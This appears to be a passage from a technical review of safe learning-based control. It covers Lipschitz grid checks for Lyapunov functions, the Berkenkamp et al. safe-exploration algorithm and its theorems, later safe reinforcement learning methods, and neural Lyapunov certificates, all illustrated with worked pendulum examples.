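For the pendulum with policy u = −kx and v = |x|, L_v is 1, L_f is 1.2 and L_π is k. With τ = 0.01, the check gives the following results:

| Gain k | L_Δv | Fall of v per step | Check passes beyond a lean of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 10% | 0.256 |
| 0.7 | 3.04 | 50% | 0.061 |
| 1.2 | 3.64 | 100% | 0.036 |
| 2.0 | 4.60 | 20% | 0.230 |

At a gain of 0.7, for example, v falls by 0.5|x| and has to fall by more than 0.0304. The gain of 0.3 has the smallest Lipschitz constant but the worst result, because v falls so slowly that even a small allowance for the gaps between grid points uses up the decrease. The result depends on the size of the decrease relative to L_Δv, so lowering L_π helps only if the policy still brings the pendulum back quickly.

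The allowance is much larger than this example needs. At a gain of 0.7, the change in v is exactly −0.5|x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, while L_Δv is 3.04. With the exact constant, the check would pass at leans beyond 0.01 for any of these gains. As with the error bounds for many steps, the constants do not account for the direction of the policy's reaction.

*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026) applies a similar check to power supplies for electric railways, in continuous time and with an estimated Lipschitz constant. The conclusion holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant. If it is too small, v may rise between two grid points that both pass the check.

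### The choice of v

The kink in |x| at zero does no harm here because, in discrete time, v only has to be continuous for the theorem and Lipschitz for the grid check. Dawson and colleagues note that researchers have used ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions in discrete time for this reason. The continuous-time version in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) requires v to be twice differentiable because it has to bound how fast dv/dt varies from state to state. In their simulated pendulum, a grid with τ = 0.002 certified a region well inside the true region of attraction, and they say that a finer grid would enlarge the certified region.

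The more common choice v = x² makes the check harder, because x² is nearly flat close to the goal. On the interval from −1 to 1, L_v is 2 and L_Δv is 6.08. At a gain of 0.7, v falls by 0.75x², so the check passes only beyond a lean of 0.285, compared with 0.061 for |x|. Using the local slope of v around each pair of states, which is only about 0.2 near a lean of 0.1, lowers the limit to about 0.065. Berkenkamp and colleagues also use local constants for v in their experiments.

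Sometimes no simple function falls at every step. Suppose the closed loop turns the state (a, b) into (0.5a + b, 0.5b). The state (0, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), so its ℓ1 size grows from 1 to 1.5. But after three steps the size is always at most 0.875 times what it was. Bobiti and Lazar use this kind of delayed decrease to build a Lyapunov function, which adds up the sizes of the present state and the next two:

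w(x_t) = ‖x_t‖ + ‖x_{t+1}‖ + ‖x_{t+2}‖.

At each step, w loses ‖x_t‖ and gains the smaller ‖x_{t+3}‖, so it decreases. Bof and colleagues prove that a sum of squared distances over enough steps is a Lyapunov function near the goal for any smooth closed loop that converges exponentially fast. The disadvantage is a larger Lipschitz constant, which requires a finer grid. In the example, w has a constant of 3.75 instead of 1.

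### Why the check fails near the goal

At the goal, v is zero and stays zero, so it cannot fall by L_Δv τ, however small τ is. Excluding only the goal does not solve the problem, because v is never negative and so can fall by at most its current value. No grid point with v(y) ≤ L_Δv τ can therefore pass the check under any policy.

Suppose that 100 grid points cover the interval from −1 to 1, at ±0.01, ±0.03, ±0.05 and so on. At a gain of 0.7, the points at ±0.01, ±0.03 and ±0.05 fail and the rest pass. The check then proves that v falls wherever |x| is at least 0.06. A grid ten times as fine shrinks the unproven interval to a tenth of its width, but no further refinement removes it.

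Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this by assuming that an initial policy already makes some small set around the goal a region of attraction. Outside that set, v falls by at least a fixed amount per step, so the state must enter the set within finitely many steps, and the assumption applies from then on. Their algorithm exempts the set from the check by setting the upper bound on v at the next state to v(x) − L_Δv τ. Very close to the goal, this value is negative and v never is, so it is not a valid upper bound. The exemption therefore doesn't prove safety near the goal, which depends on the assumption about the initial policy being true.

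A separate local proof can replace the assumption. Close to the goal, a smooth closed loop is nearly linear and has the form Ax + g(x), where the remainder g(x) shrinks faster than x. If the linear part alone converges, then for any positive definite matrix Q there is a positive definite P with

AᵀPA − P = −Q.

Let v = xᵀPx, let q be the smallest eigenvalue of Q and p the largest of P, and suppose that ‖g(x)‖ is at most γ‖x‖ in some ball around the goal. In one step, v then changes by at most

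(−q + 2p‖A‖γ + pγ²) ‖x‖²,

which is negative if γ is small enough. (Bof and colleagues leave out the factor ‖A‖, which is safe only when it is at most 1.)

For instance, a slightly more realistic pendulum model replaces 1.2x with x + 0.2 sin x. At a gain of 0.7, A is 0.5, and P = 1 gives Q = 0.75. The remainder is at most |x|/30 for leans up to 1, so v falls by at least 0.71x² throughout that interval. This local proof covers far more than the region the grid left unverified. In harder systems, the proof may hold only in a small ball around the goal, and the grid has to cover the rest. It also requires the policy to be differentiable at the goal, which a ReLU policy is not if one of its kinks lies there.

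The local proof can use a different function from the one used on the grid. Bobiti and Lazar show that the two results can be combined if some level set of the local function covers the unproven states and lies inside V(c). *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also proves the decrease separately in a small ball. Outside the ball, a solver searches small cubes around the grid points for states that violate the conditions. If it finds one, the method discards that cube's grid point and all grid points with higher values of v.

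Without an initial set or a local proof, a designer can still claim that the system ends up near the goal. At a gain of 0.7, the pendulum's lean must at some point fall below 0.06. By the Lipschitz bounds, the next lean is at most 1.2 × 1.7 × 0.06, or about 0.12. Outside the unproven interval the lean falls again, so from then on it never exceeds this bound. Bobiti and Lazar use the same reasoning to show that the state cannot leave V(c), which may be enough for safety.

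### How many grid points does a proof need?

Dawson and colleagues describe τ as half the distance between adjacent grid points. This is right along a line, but in the ℓ1 norm the corner of a d-dimensional cube is d times as far from its centre as the middle of a face. To bring the corners within τ, the points must be 2τ/d apart, so a grid over [−1, 1]^d needs (d/τ)^d points. For τ = 0.01, the numbers are:

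| State variables | Grid points | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 hours |
| 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 years |

A robot with 12 joints has at least 24 state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, and would need about 10⁸¹ points.

A lower Lipschitz bound on the policy reduces the number of grid points needed, and the reduction grows with the number of state variables, d. If v falls by at least m at every grid point that has to pass, τ can be almost as large as m / L_Δv. Halving L_Δv with the same m therefore doubles the permitted τ and divides the number of points by 2^d. If L_v is 1, L_f is 1.2 and the product of a network's layer norms gives L_π = 100, L_Δv is about 122. If a tighter calculation proves that L_π is 4, L_Δv drops to 7, and a system with four variables needs about 93,000 times fewer points. The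 policy can be the same in both cases, since a loose bound requires as many points as a steep policy. The reduction is limited because L_Δv is still 2.2 when L_π = 0.

An uneven grid also reduces the number of points. Bobiti and Lazar start with large rectangular cells, split only those that fail, and compute a separate allowance for each cell from the local derivatives. For the pendulum with v = |x| and a gain of 0.7, a cell passes if its half-width is less than 0.164 times the lean at its centre, so cells can be wide far from the goal but must be narrow close to it. 42 such cells are enough to prove a decrease for all leans between 0.001 and 1 in either direction, whereas a uniform grid needs 6,000 points. The checks are independent, so many processors can share the work. But Bobiti and Lazar acknowledge that the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

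Even when a grid isn't used for a proof, it takes too much computation as state variables are added. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* measures the size of its regions with 2,000 cells along each coordinate for a pendulum, 150 for a cart that balances a pole, and 50 for a simplified aircraft. With six state variables, 50 cells per coordinate gives 15.6 billion cells in total.

### What the Lyapunov function adds against wrong observations

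A Lyapunov function can also limit how the effects of observation errors accumulate. Suppose that without errors v shrinks by at least a factor ρ below 1 at every step, so that v(f(x, π(x))) ≤ ρ v(x). An observation error of size ε changes the action by at most L_π ε, the next state by at most L_f L_π ε, and v at the next state by at most L_v L_f L_π ε. Therefore

v(x_{t+1}) ≤ ρ v(x_t) + L_v L_f L_π ε.

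Each step multiplies the effect of earlier errors by ρ and adds at most the same amount again. In the long run, v is at most

L_v L_f L_π ε / (1 − ρ).

For the pendulum at a gain of 0.7, ρ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.2 × 0.7ε / 0.5 = 1.68ε. The exact worst case is 1.4ε. The limit is higher because it uses one constant, 1.2, for both state and action. The bound from the Lipschitz constants alone was about 1,000ε after ten steps and grew without limit after that.

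The inequality holds only while the state remains where v is known to shrink, so the errors must not push it out of V(c). At the edge, v could rise to ρc + L_v L_f L_π ε. The level set remains invariant if this is at most c, which means

ε ≤ (1 − ρ)c / (L_v L_f L_π).

For V(1), the set of leans up to 1, the condition gives these results:

| Gain k | ρ | Long-run limit on the lean | Largest error that keeps the lean within 1 |
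|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.6ε | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.68ε | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.44ε | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 12ε | 0.08 |

Reducing L_π makes the system more robust only if L_π falls by a larger proportion than 1 − ρ. When the gain drops from 0.7 to 0.3, L_π falls by more than half but 1 − ρ falls to a fifth, so the certified tolerance for errors is lower. The bound on the policy must also hold at the false observations, some of which may lie outside V(c).

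A grid check can also prove the factor ρ. At each grid point y, the computer tests whether v(f(y, π(y))) − ρ v(y) is sufficiently negative, with L_v L_f (1 + L_π) + ρ L_v in place of L_Δv. The true factor is 0.5, but the test needs a margin to cover the gaps between grid points, so the designer has to choose a larger ρ. With ρ = 0.75, τ = 0.01 and a gain of 0.7, the check passes for leans above 0.112, and the long-run limit doubles to 3.36ε. Closer to the goal, the factor needs a local proof.

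The same calculation works for other kinds of error. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025), the designer finds v for a simplified model of the system, and a mismatch of size γ between the model and the system adds at most L_v γ to v at each step. Dawson and colleagues describe how Dean and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to tighten the condition on a barrier function until it tolerates a known measurement error. The designer can use the tightened condition to work out how accurate the sensors must be, but a barrier function that satisfies it is harder to find. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues knew of no published method for learning one.

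## How do Berkenkamp et al. learn a policy without leaving the safe region?

The grid check needs the value of v at the next state, which a program that is still learning the dynamics cannot compute. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore split the dynamics into two parts,

f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is a model that an engineer derives from physics and g is its unknown error. The program can find out more about g only by taking an action on the real system and recording the next state, with some measurement noise. It must never leave the region of attraction of its present policy, but it does not know that region in advance.

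The method requires a Lyapunov function v, Lipschitz constants for h and g (whose sum serves as L_f), and an initial policy π₀ that brings the system to the goal from a small set of states around it. An engineer can often design π₀ from h, because physical models tend to be accurate near the goal and less accurate further away. The method then tries to enlarge the certified region and lower the running cost.

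### An upper limit on the next value of v

A Gaussian process supplies a prediction μ(x, u) of the next state and a standard deviation σ(x, u) for every pair of state and action. Before any measurement, its prediction is h. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the errors at two pairs are correlated, so a measurement at one pair also improves the prediction at its neighbours. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

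‖f(x, u) − μ_n(x, u)‖₁ ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u)

for all pairs and after every number n of measurements. Here σ_n is the sum of the standard deviations of all state variables. Since v has Lipschitz constant L_v, its next value is then at most

U_n(x, u) = v(μ_{n−1}(x, u)) + L_v β_n σ_{n−1}(x, u).

The grid check uses U_n in place of the true value and requires U_n(y, π(y)) < v(y) − L_Δv τ at every grid point y. A grid point can now fail because v does not decrease enough there or because the dynamics are still too uncertain, and more data can help only in the second case.

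Suppose the simplified pendulum is x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, with the policy −0.7x, v = |x| and τ = 0.01, but the engineer believes that the lean grows by only a tenth per step. Then h is 1.1x + u and the unknown error is 0.1x. The initial safe set contains leans up to 0.45. At a lean of 0.5, the model predicts a next lean of 0.20. If σ is 0.15 and β is 2, the upper limit is 0.50, so the check fails because it requires a limit below 0.47.

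The program now measures the next state at a lean of 0.45, inside the initial set, and finds it 0.045 larger than predicted. If the kernel gives the errors at 0.45 and 0.5 a correlation of 0.9 and the measurement noise is 0.01, the prediction at 0.5 rises to 0.24 and σ falls to 0.066. The upper limit drops to 0.37 and the check passes. Grid points between 0.45 and 0.5 also pass. A measurement at −0.45 lets the matching points on the other side pass, so the certified region grows to include states that the system has never visited.

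### One round of the algorithm

After each measurement, the program repeats five steps:

1. It adjusts the weights of the policy network by gradient descent, which gives a new policy π_n.
2. It keeps π_n fixed and finds the largest level c_n for which every grid point in V(c_n) passes the check.
3. It lists the pairs (x, u) for which x lies in V(c_n) and U_n(x, u) is at most c_n.
4. Among these pairs, it picks the one with the widest interval for the next value of v, drives the system to that state and takes that action.
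5. It adds the measured next state to the Gaussian process.

The third step permits actions that the policy could not use, because v may rise as long as the next state stays in V(c_n). If the program has certified leans up to 0.5, it may apply no torque at a lean of 0.3 and let the lean grow to 0.36, provided that the upper limit for the next lean is at most 0.5. π_n can then bring the rod back from wherever it ended up. Safety also doesn't depend on the first step succeeding, because the program can return to the old policy if a new one has a smaller certified region.

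The fourth step is harder to carry out on a real machine. The policy π_n moves the system towards the goal, which may be far from the most uncertain pair, and Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that some exploration policy can reach every state in V(c_n). As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) write in *ActSafe* that the method therefore needs a simulator that can generate a next state for any chosen pair. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that it relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step. These objections apply to the guarantee that exploration will be complete. They don't affect safety, because the program can take any action listed for the system's current state.

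### How the policy's Lipschitz constant enters the training

At each grid point, gradient descent tries to lower

r(x, π(x)) + γJ(μ(x, π(x))) + λ[U_n(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ].

The first two terms are the immediate cost r and the discounted future cost J under the predicted dynamics. The bracketed expression measures how far the grid point is from passing the check, and is negative if the point passes.

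The bracket grows with the policy's Lipschitz constant, because L_Δv contains L_π. Raising L_π by 1 adds λL_v L_f τ at every grid point, or 0.012 in the example with λ = 1. Training therefore makes the policy steeper only if this lowers the cost or the next value of v by more than that on average. This regularizes the policy without a separate smoothness penalty. The effect is weaker on a finer grid, which also tolerates a steeper policy. With τ = 0.001, the same increase in L_π adds only 0.0012.

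This term only encourages a low constant and does not enforce the check. Because λ stays at 1 and the bracket can be negative, a large margin at one grid point can offset a failure at another. The proof comes from the algorithm's second step, which tests each point separately and uses a conservative bound on the finished network's Lipschitz constant.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Under Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − δ, every level set V(c_n) that the algorithm certifies lies inside the true region of attraction of π_n. This probability covers all rounds together, so the risk does not build up as learning continues. The guarantee can fail only if the model's intervals do not contain the true dynamics. The theorem holds for any statistical model with valid intervals, however the algorithm chooses its measurements.

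Theorem 4 concerns exploration and needs a stronger assumption, that the model error g has a norm of at most B_g in the space of functions generated by the kernel. Roughly, this limits how large and how irregular g can be. The theorem then sets

β_n = B_g + 4s√(Γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s is the noise level and Γ_n is the most information that the measurements made in n rounds could provide about g.

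Berkenkamp and colleagues compare their algorithm with a hypothetical oracle that starts from the same safe pairs. For every pair found safe, the oracle is given the next value of v to within ε. It uses the Lipschitz constants to extend this information to neighbouring pairs, chooses the policy with the largest certified region, and repeats until it finds nothing new. Theorem 4 guarantees that, with high probability, the algorithm achieves full exploration, meaning it finds every pair this oracle finds, after finitely many measurements and without leaving the region of attraction. The algorithm also never accepts a pair that an oracle with perfect accuracy would reject.

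Full exploration can still leave out part of the true region of attraction, because the oracle is limited to the same v, grid and Lipschitz constants. If the motor of the simplified pendulum is limited to ±1, the true region contains all leans below 5. With a gain of 0.7 and τ = 0.01, the grid check fails beyond about 4.8, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, because v falls too slowly there. A badly chosen v can exclude far more of the true region, since the certified region always has the shape of one of v's level sets.

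The number of measurements n must satisfy

n / (β_n² Γ_n) ≥ C q (N + 1) L_v² / ε²,

where q is the number of state variables, N is the number of pairs that a perfect oracle would find safe, and C is 8/ln(1 + 1/s²). (The theorem as printed divides by L_v², but the proof in the appendix multiplies by it.) With two state variables, L_v = 1, s = ε = 0.01 and only 1,000 safe pairs, this comes to more than 17 million measurements even if β_n²Γ_n is just 1. The number is so high because the proof allows for the possibility that each batch of measurements adds only one pair to the safe set. The theorem proves that exploration ends, but it is no guide to how long it takes in practice.

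*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves a related result for a method in which a larger safe zone provides data for a better model, which in turn allows a larger safe zone. Neither gets worse during this process, which converges to an equilibrium between the two.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. The prior model h was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model applies too little torque to hold up the heavier simulated pendulum except near the upright position, so the initial safe region was small.

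The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each. To represent errors from the wrong parameters and from the conversion to discrete time steps, the Gaussian process combined a linear kernel with a Matérn kernel, which allows for less regular functions. For v, the program used an estimate of the policy's total future cost, interpolated between points in the state space.

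After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

Berkenkamp et al. tested the method only in simulation, on a system with just two state variables. They compared the learned policy with the initial policy but not with one from another learning algorithm, so the experiment does not show how much the safety requirement reduces performance. The simulation let them check the certified region against the true one, which is rarely possible on a real machine.

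### Where the program departs from the theory

The theorems describe an algorithm that finds the policy with the largest certified region in every round. This optimization is intractable, so the implementation trains a policy first and then computes its certified region. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the exploration guarantee. The safety guarantee would still hold if the intervals were as wide as the theory requires.

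In the experiment, however, they fixed β at 2, because the theoretical intervals are so wide that learning would need much more data. They note that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state, rather than at all states together. For two state variables with equal and independent uncertainty, an interval with β = 2 contains the next state about 99 per cent of the time. If a certificate depended on 100 independent intervals, all of them would be right about 39 per cent of the time. The real chance is higher because errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, and v may still decrease at a state whose interval is wrong. But Theorem 3 does not cover the experiment, so the evidence for its safety is that the pendulum never fell and that the certified region lay inside the true one.

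Another gap concerns the states near the goal, which the grid check cannot cover. They are assumed to be safe under π₀, but the program then uses a different policy. The assumption carries over only if the new policy takes the same actions as π₀ there. Otherwise the designer has to switch back to π₀ near the goal or prove that the new policy is safe there.

Using the total future cost as v also requires care. Berkenkamp and colleagues justify it with the equation v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x))), by which v falls at each step by the cost r. This holds only without discounting. The J in their training objective has a discount factor γ, so

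J(f(x, π(x))) = (J(x) − r(x, π(x))) / γ,

which is smaller than J(x) only if r is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). A positive cost is not enough. In the earlier example of the uncontrolled pendulum with γ = 0.99, J is about 72 at a lean of 0.001. The cost there is only 0.001, far below the required 0.72, so J rises as the rod falls over.

The grid check would reject such a function, so discounting can shrink the certified region but cannot by itself produce a false certificate. Theorem 4 is a greater concern because it assumes that v stays fixed during learning. If the program recomputes J for each new policy, the level sets change shape, and the proof that the safe set never shrinks no longer applies.

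### Later methods

To avoid choosing v by hand, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained a neural network as the Lyapunov function and adapted its level sets to the shape of the largest safe region (*The Lyapunov Neural Network*, 2018). They too tested their method on a simulated pendulum.

The grid is the main obstacle in systems with more state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest refining it only where necessary, but several later methods don't use a grid. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, plan a short sequence of actions at every step and use a Gaussian process to bound where the system could go. Each plan must end in a known safe set, so a safe action is always available at the next step. This replaces one large calculation before the policy acts with a smaller one at every step, which As and colleagues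 consider computationally demanding to run in real time.

The model used by a planner or safety filter of this kind may be too uncertain to certify any action. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) handles this case by trying actions to gather the missing information before the system can leave the safe set. It proves that the system stays safe with high probability if the controller samples it often enough.

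Other successors instead define safety as keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a budget, where each harmful event has a cost, such as 1 for a collision. As et al. consider all models consistent with the data and allow only policies that stay within the budget under the worst of them. Their algorithm first runs the allowed policy that should reveal most about the dynamics, and later the one with the highest reward. The worst-case cost has the same role as U_n in the 2017 method, but needs no Lyapunov function.

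With Gaussian processes, this algorithm incurred no costs while learning on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. A version that relied on the model's average prediction incurred costs but ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and first collected data for 200,000 steps, during which safety did not count. Violations afterwards were much rarer than with the other methods they tested, but still occurred.

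Wendl and colleagues start from a safe but cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come, and switches to the cautious policy if the sum would exceed the budget. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 steps per second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the reward rose to about twice that of the initial policy, and the measured costs stayed within the budget throughout.

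*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite number of possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under each of them. Its safety theorem relies on Gaussian noise in the dynamics and contains no Lipschitz constant for the dynamics or the policy. If two models predict nearly the same next state, the noise makes their next-state distributions overlap almost completely, so their expected costs are also close.

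The price is a very large number of samples. One sampled model must come within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, and the algorithm reduces the budget by

ζ √d · T² C_max / s_w

to allow for the remaining difference, where d is the number of state variables, T the length of the episode, C_max the highest cost per step and s_w the noise level. For d = 2, T = 100, C_max = 1 and s_w = 0.1, keeping this reduction below 1 requires ζ to be less than about 0.000007. If the model error has a norm of up to 3, the theorem requires at least 24,000 samples for 95 per cent confidence that one is close enough, and many more for so small a ζ. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

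They also tested their method on a race car, after training it on recorded drives. The car improved on its initial policy and met its safety constraint in three training runs. The constraint limited the expected severity of collisions, measured by the kinetic energy lost, but did not rule out every collision. Both race-car tests replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. The theorems do not establish that this measure is reliable.

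Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add an opponent that also influences the next state, such as another driver who refuses to give way. Their method keeps the Lipschitz assumptions on the dynamics and the policy but gives up safety in every episode. It guarantees only that the average violation per episode tends to zero, and the total may still grow without limit. The bound on the loss of reward contains the factor

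[(1 + L_f + 2L_σ) √(1 + L_π² + L_o²)]^H,

where L_σ and L_o are the constants of the model's uncertainty and of the opponent's policy, and H is the number of steps. Even with L_σ = L_o = 0, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, the factor is about 10²¹ after 50 steps. Without a Lyapunov function, the Lipschitz constants again compound from step to step.

| Method | Assumptions of 2017 that it drops | Assumptions that it keeps | Safety guarantee |
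|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Lyapunov function, grid, L_π | L_f, bounded model error, initial safe policies | Expected cost within budget in every episode |
| Wendl and colleagues | Lyapunov function, grid, L_π | L_f, bounded model error, initial safe policy | Expected cost within budget in every episode |
| Vignola and colleagues | Lyapunov function, grid, L_π, L_f | Bounded model error, initial safe policy | Expected cost within budget in every episode |
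| Ganguly and colleagues | Lyapunov function, grid, initial safe policy | L_f, L_π, valid model intervals | Average violation tends to zero |

The first three guarantees hold with high probability, like that of Berkenkamp et al., but they are weaker. A budget of 0.1 collisions per episode allows one collision in every ten episodes on average, whereas a system inside a region of attraction never leaves it. All four methods also reset the system after each episode. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. identify learning without resets and enforcing constraints at individual states as open problems.

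## How are Lyapunov functions learned and checked when they are neural networks?

The 2017 algorithm needs a Lyapunov function before learning starts, and most of the successors described above avoid this requirement by not using one. Another group of methods keeps the Lyapunov function but trains a neural network to represent it, often together with the policy. The survey by Dawson and colleagues describes this work as of 2022, covering Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics, which are used to prove that neighbouring trajectories converge.

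In their survey, Dawson and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, require a Lipschitz policy when a certificate determines the actions, and describe Lipschitz bounds as one of several ways to check a certificate. The survey is not about training policies under a Lipschitz limit.

Before neural networks, designers often searched for polynomial Lyapunov functions. That approach requires polynomial dynamics, and the search is convex only if the designer fixes either the policy or the Lyapunov function. It also scales badly, because the number of terms in a degree-d polynomial of n state variables grows roughly as nᵈ, whereas the first layer of a network with d units has only about nd weights.

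### Training on sampled violations

Write each condition on the certificate as c_i(x) ≤ 0. In continuous time, for example, the decrease condition becomes dv/dt ≤ 0, with strict inequality away from the goal if the system is to converge. The training program draws N random states and minimizes

Σ_i (α_i / N) Σ_j max(c_i(x_j), 0),

where α_i is the weight of condition i. A state that satisfies a condition adds nothing to this loss, and a state that violates it adds the size of the violation. Nobody has to label the data, because the program can compute the violations from v and the dynamics.

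A loss of zero on the sampled states does not prove that v satisfies the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region. Suppose v rises in a square that covers a ten-thousandth of the sampled area. If the program draws 10,000 states uniformly at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that all of them miss the square. Training adds to the problem because it adjusts v to satisfy the conditions at the same states that are used to compute the loss.

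The same loss can train a policy network, because dv/dt depends on the actions. The designer can use the certificate loss alone, add a term that rewards the policy for imitating an expert, or combine the loss with an ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Dawson and colleagues credit Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) with the first method that trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together. It certified a larger region of attraction than they obtained with a fixed linear policy or with polynomials.

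Training a barrier function requires labeling each sampled state as safe or unsafe. For a satellite that must stay within a certain range of another, Dawson and colleagues train a network with two layers of 256 units on 100,000 states to output the barrier value h. The loss penalizes positive values of h at safe states and negative values at unsafe ones. It also penalizes states where no suitable thrust keeps h from rising too fast.

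### Letting the certificate choose the action

Some methods do not train a policy network at all. In many mechanical systems the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that

dv/dt = a(x) + b(x)u.

Here a(x) is the rate at which v would change without any action, and b(x) is the effect of each unit of action. A control Lyapunov function is a function v for which every state has some action that makes v fall. The policy then picks the smallest such action, by minimizing ‖u‖² subject to

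a(x) + b(x)u ≤ −c v(x),

where c sets how fast v must fall. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every time step. Replacing ‖u‖² with ‖u − π_r(x)‖² turns it into a filter for another policy π_r, such as one from reinforcement learning. The filter passes on π_r's action if it makes v fall fast enough and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Because it looks only one step ahead, Dawson and colleagues report that a controller of this kind can run at least ten times as often as one that plans robustly over many steps.

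In a continuous-time version of the simplified pendulum, dx/dt = 0.2x + u, take v = x². The condition with c = 1 is 0.4x² + 2xu ≤ −x², and the smallest action that satisfies it is u = −0.7x. With c = 2, it is u = −1.2x. A faster decrease therefore requires a stronger motor and a policy with a higher Lipschitz constant. If the torque is limited to ±1, the program with c = 1 has no solution for leans above 1.43, although the motor can recover from any lean below 5.

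The choice of v matters more for the full pendulum, whose state includes the angular velocity ω. The function ψ² + ω² is not a control Lyapunov function, because when the rod leans but is momentarily at rest, the function's rate of change is zero whatever the motor does. Adding the cross term ψω solves this. If the motor has no torque limit, v = ψ² + ψω + ω² satisfies the condition for every c up to 1.

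Dawson and colleagues state that the resulting policy is Lipschitz if the set of permitted actions is convex. Convexity is not enough for this v. Take a frictionless rod of unit mass and length, with g = 1 and c = 1. At ψ = 0.2 and ω = −0.1, the torque has no effect on v, which falls at exactly the required rate. At a slightly higher velocity, the program returns a torque of about −0.3, and at a slightly lower one, it returns zero. The policy therefore jumps and has no Lipschitz constant, even though every torque is permitted and the set of permitted actions is thus convex.

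The jump disappears if, at every state other than the goal, some permitted action makes v fall faster than required. The policy is then locally Lipschitz away from the goal, provided that the dynamics and the gradient of v are Lipschitz and that the actions either have no limits or each have a separate limit. The policy can still be steep. In the example, its slope with respect to the velocity close to that state is about 62 for c = 0.9 and about 14 for c = 0.5.

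The same program can enforce safety while encouraging progress toward the goal. Dawson and colleagues add a barrier function, whose condition the action must always satisfy, and a Lyapunov condition, which the action may violate with a penalty. A robot can then stop approaching its goal to avoid an obstacle, but it may get stuck if no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

### The survey's pendulum example

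To learn a control Lyapunov function for the inverted pendulum, Dawson and colleagues use a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a rectangle. At each state they solve a relaxed quadratic program, which minimizes

u² + 100r, subject to a(x) + b(x)u ≤ −v(x) + r and r ≥ 0.

The slack r measures how far the chosen action falls short of the required decrease. The training loss includes v at the goal, with weight 10, and the average slack, with weight 1,000. Two more terms, each with weight 1, penalize any rise in v, one using the derivative and the other using a short simulated step. Dawson and colleagues note that these two terms are not strictly necessary but can help training.

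The slack also makes the policy smoother. The objective is lower with some slack than with a torque of more than 50|b(x)|, so the torque goes to zero wherever it has no effect on v. In the example above, the jump of 0.3 becomes a steep but continuous change. However, v then falls more slowly than required in a narrow band of states.

In the simulated trajectories that Dawson and colleagues plot, v falls as the pendulum moves to the upright position, but the example does not include a proof that v falls everywhere. The printed loss also has no term that makes v positive away from the goal, so a network that outputs zero everywhere would achieve a perfect loss of zero. Dawson and colleagues say they train v to be positive, which suggests the printed formula is incomplete.

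### Statistical bounds, grids and solvers

The easiest way to check a trained certificate is to test it on many new random states. If v satisfies its conditions at all 10,000 states tested, one can be 95 per cent confident that violations occupy less than 0.03 per cent of the region. This bound is weak when there are many state variables. With six variables, a box a quarter as wide as the region in every direction occupies only 0.024 per cent of its volume, so violations could fill the box and still satisfy the bound. A system could start inside that box or pass through it on the way to the goal. Statistical learning theory gives similar bounds for the training states themselves, but Dawson and colleagues describe them as conservative.

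The Lipschitz check on a grid, derived earlier, leaves no such gaps, but it requires many grid points and a large allowance between them. Dawson and colleagues add that it helps little during training because designers usually run it only afterward.

During training, a solver can search for a state that violates a Lyapunov condition. If it finds one, the training algorithm adds that state to the data and retrains the networks. The process ends when the solver proves that no violation exists. For ReLU networks and piecewise linear dynamics, the search is a mixed-integer program of the kind that Jordan and Dimakis use to compute exact Lipschitz constants. For other dynamics, designers use solvers such as dReal, which decide whether a set of nonlinear inequalities has a solution.

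These solvers' running time typically grows exponentially with the number of units in the certificate network. Dawson and colleagues report that, by 2022, researchers had demonstrated the mixed-integer approach on certificates with 16 units and the dReal approach on up to 30. General tools for verifying networks reached just under 200 units, and no method for certificates worked well above 100. Their own pendulum network has 128 hidden units, so it was too large.

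### Bounds for a whole box of states

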